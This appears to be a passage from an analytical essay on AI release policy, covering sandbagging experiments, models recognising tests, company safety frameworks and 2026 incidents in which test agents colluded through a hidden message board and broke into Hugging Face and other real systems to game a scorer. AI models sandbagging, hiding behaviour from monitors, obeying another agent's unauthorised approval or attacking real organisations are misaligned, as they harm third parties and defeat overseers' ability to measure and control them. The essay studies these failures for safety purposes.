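METR had no reliable measurement of Sol but still reached a fairly reassuring conclusion. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This reasoning is sensible, but METR had to rely partly on a forecast because the testing had not worked. Forecasts are unreliable, which is the reason for testing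 a model before deciding whether to release it.

### The evaluation gap

Test results also differ from real use for reasons other than cheating and weak harnesses. Bengio and colleagues describe three main limits of current testing.

Many benchmarks, or standard tests, do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to test. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut that would not help it with a real problem, so its score is too high. Outsiders often can't judge the quality of a benchmark because its data and methods are secret or inconsistent. Testing some dangerous abilities directly would require the model to take part in weapons development, so testers have to rely on proxies.

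A test may also stop distinguishing between models. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether a model could run a campaign to manipulate people. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and used simulated people instead of real ones.

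The second limit is that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs, yet their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models. In another study, models that did well on medical benchmarks gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in some of more than 300,000 real interactions.

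Tests before release miss things partly because real work is messier than a test. Ziosi and colleagues point out that real tasks often have vague goals and results that are hard to measure. They also note that most tests examine a single model, although models increasingly work with people and with each other. More realistic tests are slow and expensive.

Testers also can't anticipate every way a model might fail. It has too many possible uses, and even small changes to a request can affect the response. For example, researchers have found that simply rewording a harmful request can get a model to comply even though it was trained to refuse.

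Developers can fix some of these problems by improving their tests, especially where a benchmark measures the wrong thing. Predicting how a model will behave in real use is harder because it requires data from real use, and developers have little of it before release. Nobody can list every failure in advance, as Zuckerberg argued, so a developer that waits for a complete list will never release anything.

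### Underperforming on purpose

A model may perform below its true ability during a test, which is called *sandbagging*. Researchers have observed this in experiments, according to Bengio and colleagues. If it happened in a test for dangerous abilities, the developer might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers could detect when a model was sandbagging. Researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the hidden ability. The other three performed normally but had harmless oddities that might make them look suspicious. The second team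 had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

The second team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception inside the models. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging the three that weren't sandbagging. It then had another 80 hours, when it could also train the models. This helped it find the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still judged only two of the five correctly, which was worse than chance.

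Models trained to underperform may differ from models that do so on their own. Taylor and colleagues say a model that reasons openly about underperforming would probably be easier to catch, while one that adapts to the testers' methods could be harder. They also used only a few models and one team of testers, so nobody can calculate a general detection rate from their results.

Released models have shown little sign so far of sandbagging in ordinary use. Anthropic's monitoring found no instances in Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. That is mildly reassuring, but Taylor and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that monitoring would have found every instance.

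### Recognising a test

A model might also behave differently because it has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. Testers noticed it as early as 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was searching a long document for an odd sentence and remarked that someone might have "inserted [it] as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

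*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real conversations. The researchers showed each model records of both and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest in its range. The researchers had to use public conversations, which may not resemble those a particular company's model has with its users.

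In a harder test, AISI paired real records with artificial copies and asked Opus 5 to pick out the real one in each pair. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for Opus 4.7, an older model.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so researchers also count how often models mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. The rates vary widely. Li and colleagues cite reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Opus 5 mentioned it in 9.8% of runs in AISI's main test, which AISI had worked to make realistic. *Towards Understanding Specification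 Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such remarks were extremely rare in its tests of whether models exploit loopholes.

Some of this variation comes from the tests, since a model is more likely to comment on an implausible situation. But a model's silence is also poor evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models and found in each an internal pattern that distinguished tests from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had recognized a test, and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which answers would contain one.

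For a release decision, it matters whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The evidence is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. When researchers added a note saying that the prompt was a test of the model's behaviour, the bias fell greatly in almost every model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other experiments. In one, researchers added remarks about being tested to models' reasoning or removed them, and this changed how often the models acted covertly. In another, strengthening or weakening models' awareness of being tested changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

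By contrast, Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also describes research by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that a model can be good at one and poor at the other. So a high score on Li and colleagues' benchmark does not show that a model's other test results are wrong, but it does mean testers can't take them at face value.

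The effect is probably most serious in tests of propensity, where a model can look good by behaving well while it is being watched. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotaging safety research when shown records in which they had apparently already started. Opus 5 did so in only 2 of 1,482 runs, compared with 13.6% of runs for Mythos 5. AISI said it could not be confident that the Opus 5 result represented real use, because the model might have recognised the test and acted accordingly without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues describe another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

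Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which gave METR some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more concerned, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't determine whether they have, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A developer would then have to decide whether to release a model with excellent test results that nobody could interpret.

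### Further training, model internals and safety margins

Testers can counter sandbagging fairly well, at least in experiments so far. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, which made it less useful for identifying those that were. But a developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how well it can do the task, not why it did badly before. If one example makes a model much better at a dangerous task, anyone who can train the model could get the same result.

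The method requires a correct solution to the task testers are worried about, because training on examples of other tasks did not work. For the most dangerous abilities, testers may not have one. Taylor and colleagues also think that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform in pursuit of a goal of their own.

Researchers can also look for warning signs inside the model. A common tool is a *probe*, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a model to estimate whether, for example, it is being deceptive. In the sandbagging experiment, a probe correctly flagged one of the two underperforming models on many tests. But it also gave false alarms on models that were not sandbagging, and the team found it difficult to know when to trust it. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity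 so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. This is promising, but they had trained in the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for. Outside testers often lack the access needed to try such methods.

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and testers can read it for signs that a model has detected the test or is deliberately underperforming. This check may become less reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the content of their reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

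A developer can also leave a safety margin by treating a model as dangerous before tests prove that it is. If a developer considers a 40% success rate dangerous and thinks better tools could double a model's rate within a year, it can add safeguards once the model reaches 20%. Anthropic left such a margin when it decided to protect Opus 5 against the first weapons scenario without being sure that the model was capable of it.

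Margins also restrict harmless models and uses. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's protections against cyberattacks and accepted that they would block some legitimate work. In the earlier example, the imperfect test caught 80% of dangerous models and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones, and following it was worth 4.1. A stricter pass mark that catches 90% of dangerous models but stops 20% of safe ones would raise the value to 5.2. The stricter mark remains the better choice until it stops about 32% of safe models, because in this example releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good.

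To choose a margin, a developer needs to know roughly how far off the test could be. It can estimate this for ordinary errors, such as too few runs or a slightly outdated harness. But for Sol, METR's highest figure was more than 20 times its lowest. To cover that difference, OpenAI would have had to treat a model measured at 11 hours as though it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

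## Rules fixed in advance and judgement after the results

A developer that leaves a safety margin has decided, before it sees the model, to add safeguards once a test score passes a certain point, however people in the company feel about that score on the day. While the model is still being planned, the developer can make the whole release decision this way, by naming the capability that worries it and how it will respond. The evaluation then only has to show which case applies.

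### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky worked on *if-then commitments* with METR in 2023 and explained them to a wider audience in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In such a commitment, a developer agrees that if a model has capability X, it will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. People can agree on this without agreeing about when dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them next year thinks the commitment will soon bring in important safeguards, while someone who thinks they will never arrive expects it to require little beyond the testing.

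Karnofsky calls the capability that activates the commitment a *tripwire*. In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise.

If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it. Since the weights exist as soon as the model is trained, Karnofsky thinks the developer will probably have to pause when warning signs appear, before a model reaches the tripwire.

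Testers can't give such people the model and count how many succeed, because that would be dangerous. It would also be slow and expensive. To rule out a 10% success rate, about 30 participants would all have to fail. Testing a single model this way would take half a year and, at $50,000 per participant, cost $1.5 million.

Karnofsky suggests simpler substitutes. Participants could work with a germ that does not spread between people but is about as hard to produce. A human expert could stand in for a future model by answering novices' questions by chat, which would show testers where people most need help. Most testing in 2024 was simpler still, consisting of questions about chemistry and biology. These are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score doesn't show that a model is close. Karnofsky therefore wants the commitment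 to take effect when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

The commitment also helps a company plan ahead. If the company expects a model with the tripwire capability in two years, it can work out what security and filters it will need by then and start hiring. Rough forecasts are good enough for this.

Karnofsky acknowledged the weaknesses. Some harms build up through many small incidents, and people may do better to notice and react to these than to prepare for them. The worst risks may be ones nobody has thought of, although strong security for the model's weights would help against many of them. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thought regulation would eventually have to replace those promises. In the meantime, he suggested, a company could include an escape clause allowing it to stop keeping its commitments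 if a competitor that did not follow them was close to building a more capable model.

That clause is reasonable for a company that fears losing to a reckless rival. But it makes the company's promise depend on what its rivals do, and outsiders can rarely tell how close a rival is.

### Four frameworks compared

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar ones. By the end of 2025 twelve companies, including Meta, had one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared all twelve for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The table below follows their assessment except in Anthropic's row. Anthropic rewrote its policy while they were finishing the assessment, so that row comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which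 took effect in July.

| Company | Capability threshold | Required safeguard | Who decides | Freedom to depart from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four, including significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon | For that threshold: misuse filters, access controls, constant attempts to break the protections, and security for the weights | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and a separate trust must also approve | Must delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
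| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels in each category of risk it tracks | Safeguards that staff set out in a report | Company leadership, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse a decision | Leadership can accept the remaining risk, and can decide without the advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels", such as added help in reference scenarios for weapons | Safeguards that it tailors to each risk | An "appropriate governance function" that it does not name | Can justify a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors already pose |
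| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario | Mitigations that it reassesses while the model is in use | A leadership team | The threshold does not cover help that people can already get elsewhere |

Every company in the table has thresholds, but most have kept some freedom to depart from them. Under Meta's threshold and Google DeepMind's provision on competitors, the least careful company can in effect loosen its competitors' rules, because once it has released a model that helps people make a weapon, no later model "uniquely" enables them to do so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold puts a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

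Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's earlier policy came top with 34%, Cohere's came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard was demanding for a young industry. The researchers also judged only what companies had written down, and a company may behave better or worse than its written policy. An imaginary company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the existing frameworks would score 54%, so companies could do much better without inventing anything.

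The companies did best on procedure. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. They did much worse at explaining what would make them refuse. A typical framework lists the reports executives will receive, but not the results that would stop a release. No company scored above 25% for stating how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could check, and many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". When they wrote about pausing, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

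The frameworks were also weak on dangers nobody had named beforehand. Nine companies scored zero on commitments to look for them. Meta was the only company to commit to looking for new kinds of risk after release and adding them to its assessments, which fits Zuckerberg's doubt in 2024 that anyone could list all the harms up front. The median score for preventing a model from escaping its developer's control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

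Outsiders would find it hard to correct these weaknesses, because none of the twelve companies promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. Seven also had no internal audit of how they managed AI risk.

Some of the rules became vaguer between versions. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling its 2020–2024 rate. The next version instead used unspecified "historical rates" for comparison. The company also removed the names of the three councils that had overseen its decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it "may" do so. Neither company explained its changes, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had learned something or simply wanted more discretion.

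### Four decisions in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both had to apply their thresholds to new models in 2026. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" in cybersecurity, making it the first model the company had launched with that designation. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents the designation as a precaution. The rule worked as Karnofsky had hoped, since OpenAI did not wait for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

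GPT-6 Astra was a harder test. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began a rollout to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. Axios reported that OpenAI would reserve the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

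OpenAI can release a model two days after it is called Critical because the threshold concerns what the model can do, while the release decision also depends on how much risk remains after safeguards. Karnofsky described OpenAI's original framework, under which the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. Even under those rules, a very capable model could qualify for release if its safeguards were good enough.

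The threshold led OpenAI to tighten its internal controls and restrict who could use the most dangerous abilities. Whether the safeguards were good enough remained a matter of judgement. Nobody outside the company could have predicted from the word "Critical" that a release would follow that week.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The reported reasons were deception and a failure to stay reliably within the model's authorised scope. These are propensities rather than capabilities, so a capability threshold would not catch them, and OpenAI stopped the release by judgement.

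A developer could also set a threshold for propensities, for example by promising not to release a model that exceeds its authorised scope more than once in 10,000 runs. But checking such a low rate would take about 30,000 runs without a violation, and the model might behave well only because it had recognised the test.

Anthropic's policy partly deals with this. One of its four thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic thinks the developer of such systems should make a strong argument that they will not do so, which can include evidence that they lack a tendency to deceive. Capability and access determine when the developer has to make this argument, and propensity is part of the argument itself. This is sensible, though the strength of the argument depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

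Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, was more routine. The system card reports that the model had reached the threshold for help with known weapons but not the one for developing new weapons. Anthropic had used protections for the lower threshold since May 2025, so it could apply the rule with little new work or delay. A rule is much harder to keep when a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards exist.

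### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment had an exception, which Stelling and colleagues quote. Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if competitors lacked equivalent ones, so that it would add little to the overall risk. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

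When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, one of its three main reasons was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

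Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertainty about whether a model has crossed one is not very persuasive.

Another reason was that governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had expected them to help by the time models became much more dangerous, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

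The third reason was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards it would need at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

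In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

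The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still contains two promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

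Neither promise covers a close race in which only some competitors are careful. That seems the most likely situation, and commercial pressure would be strongest there. In such a race, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause seriously. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve.

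The promises also depend on a threshold that is hard to recognise. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is about to, plausibly because of automated research. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the speed means it grows 81-fold, as much as in two ordinary years. The comparison is with the fastest pace over at least three generations of models, so nobody can settle it by testing one new model.

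Anthropic has clarified this definition twice. In July it decided that the threshold would not apply if AI were only preventing progress from slowing down. This makes sense, because the company wants to detect runaway acceleration, but it also shows how much a company may still have to decide after setting a rule in advance.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He credited the company with admitting the change before the old pledge required it to act. He also reported that Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, had argued for the change and now considered specific commitments a mistake. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led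 the rewrite said that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, was more sympathetic. GovAI thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it would not follow. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

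The old pledge had never forced Anthropic to pause, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it if it had. Anthropic dropped the pledge while the danger was still only predicted, earlier than supporters of fixed rules would have hoped.

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and several earlier changes also gave the company more freedom. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard to leave out sophisticated insiders. It said that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's protections, and that few employees could steal the weights. Other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for instance, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power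 to request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

Specific rules made it possible to see when Anthropic fell short. In its log of revisions, Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. The delay would have been hard to identify if the rules had only required evaluations "as appropriate". Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

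Anthropic now relies more on public goals with dates that it does not treat as binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met one of these goals almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters and compared the results with those of outsiders it paid to do the same. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

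On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. The company had made clear in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit.

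Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. One day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost, but it is a reason to doubt that commercial pressure always favours release.

### Meta's decisions since 2024

Meta has a framework, but it has still decided whether to publish weights largely case by case, as Zuckerberg described in 2024. In a July 2025 memo, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark and kept its weights private. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

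These decisions fit two explanations equally well. Meta may be examining each model and publishing the weights only when that seems safe, or it may be keeping its most valuable models to itself and publishing the others. Without a standard that Meta had set beforehand, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

Case-by-case judgement has not always led Meta to release quickly. In September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta also plans to give its board a role in its release criteria, which could make its judgement easier to check if the board publishes the criteria before it sees the model. If the board only approves decisions afterwards, more people will share responsibility for them, but outsiders will know no more about them.

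### Freedom to be stricter and freedom to be looser

The main argument for a fixed rule is that the people who write it are under less pressure than the people who apply it. On release day a company has a finished model, a launch date and perhaps a competitor about to announce something similar. But the company that wrote the rule can also rewrite it, so the rule protects against pressure only to the extent that changing it is difficult or embarrassing. Anthropic explained its rewrite at length and drew more criticism than Google DeepMind, which changed its wording without explanation. This discourages companies from being open about such changes.

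Judgement works better than fixed rules when a danger does not match any threshold. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in November were both stricter than a simple capability threshold would have required. But if OpenAI releases a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders will have no published figure for how often a model may exceed its authorised scope, so they will not be able to check whether the successor has improved enough.

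A company can keep much of the benefit of both a fixed rule and later judgement by allowing its managers to be stricter than the rule but not looser. In the earlier invented example, following an imperfect test was worth 4.1, but only about 0.3 if managers released a quarter of the models that failed. Suppose instead that managers may only hold back models that passed, and that warning signs the test did not measure lead them to hold back half of the dangerous models that passed and 5% of the safe ones. The value then rises to 5.7. If the warning signs meant nothing and managers held back 5% of all the models that passed, the value would fall only to 3.9.

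Making a rule too strict does little harm in this example. A company that thinks its rule is far too strict will want to loosen it, and sometimes it will be right, such as when a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing. It could still commit to applying any looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to train. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it could change a rule one day and release a model under the new rule the next.

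## Risks and pressures that arise before release

Even a strict rule about release does not cover what a model does before it is released. The argument for waiting assumes that a developer can build and examine a model without doing much harm, and can still refuse to release it afterwards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, so developers can no longer assume that examining a model is harmless.

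### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how good several of its models were at hacking. In the test, a model has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task on their own. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

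OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran its test with fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to find out what the models could do.

Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw in the way the test required. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages that other agents could read, and they began sharing ideas for cheating. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them took part in an attack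 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for its messaging system. Over the following week, agents also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

OpenAI and METR describe the motive slightly differently. OpenAI says a primary cause was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored, not to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they could produce the correct answer to any task. But they expected the scorer to check how they had found it, so they looked for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier. OpenAI also reports this, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.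 In both, the agents attacked a real company to get a better test score, and hiding the answers more carefully would probably not have stopped them.

Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left. Others recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. One held back until another agent, which had no authority to do so, posted a message authorising it to go ahead.

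METR's findings have some limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

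OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were. They repaired the affected system and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents.

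OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company later found that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that staff struggled to keep up.

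OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the research model's weights. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

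### What Anthropic found when it looked

The incident prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest of the six runs dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

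Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company meant they were online, so they did not have to escape from anything. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and it continued after recognising that the system was real. In another case, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real.

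Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the runs in which the model believed what it had been told, but less fair for Opus 4.7. The company is rightly cautious about the newer model's better behaviour, because three cases are too few to show a trend.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer that examined a sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic found them because it reviewed the whole set after learning from another company's accident what to look for.

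### Examining a model is a way of using it

Modern capability evaluations involve having a model attempt the tasks being tested. To learn whether a model can hack, testers have to let it try, with good tools and plenty of time, and they often switch off the safeguards that would hide its abilities.

A single run in testing can be riskier than one in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A released model runs far more often, and some of its users mean harm, but a company still can't assume that all the risk comes after release.

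Testers also need to decide how securely to contain a model before they know what it can do. Anthropic points out that testing a model without safeguards is safe only if the containment works. If testers underestimate a model's hacking ability, they may put it in an environment it can break out of, and it could cause harm during the test that was meant to correct their estimate. So a developer needs to forecast a model's abilities even if it plans to base its release decision entirely on tests.

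Stronger containment makes tests less accurate. Testing a model without internet access doesn't measure how well it would do with access, and a test that understates the model's ability may lead the company to release it with too few safeguards. One solution is to test in stages, starting with a few tightly controlled runs and allowing more tools as evidence accumulates. OpenAI did something similar in August when it ran smaller training runs and evaluations before restarting the large training run.

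Testers can also replace real targets with decoys. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a simulation in which a model could attack the systems around it instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Decoys make it safer to test for this behaviour, but Astra may have done well partly because it recognised the test.

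The harm so far has been small compared with the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face lost limited private data. In the earlier worked example, training the model was a mistake only if the harm before the decision was quite large, far larger than in these incidents. But the size of the harm depended on what the agents happened to be trying to do. Hundreds of agents were inside another company's systems for several days before anyone at OpenAI knew, and they used that time to try to improve their test scores.

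The incident also shows that a policy focused on release can miss models that a company doesn't plan to release. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model at the centre of the incident, so it might never have had to decide whether the model was safe enough to release. OpenAI has since said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and it now requires safeguards for models at Astra's level during development as well as before release.

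### Internal use for AI research

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and held the model back from the public for about four months. During that time, only its own staff and a limited number of outside organisations had access.

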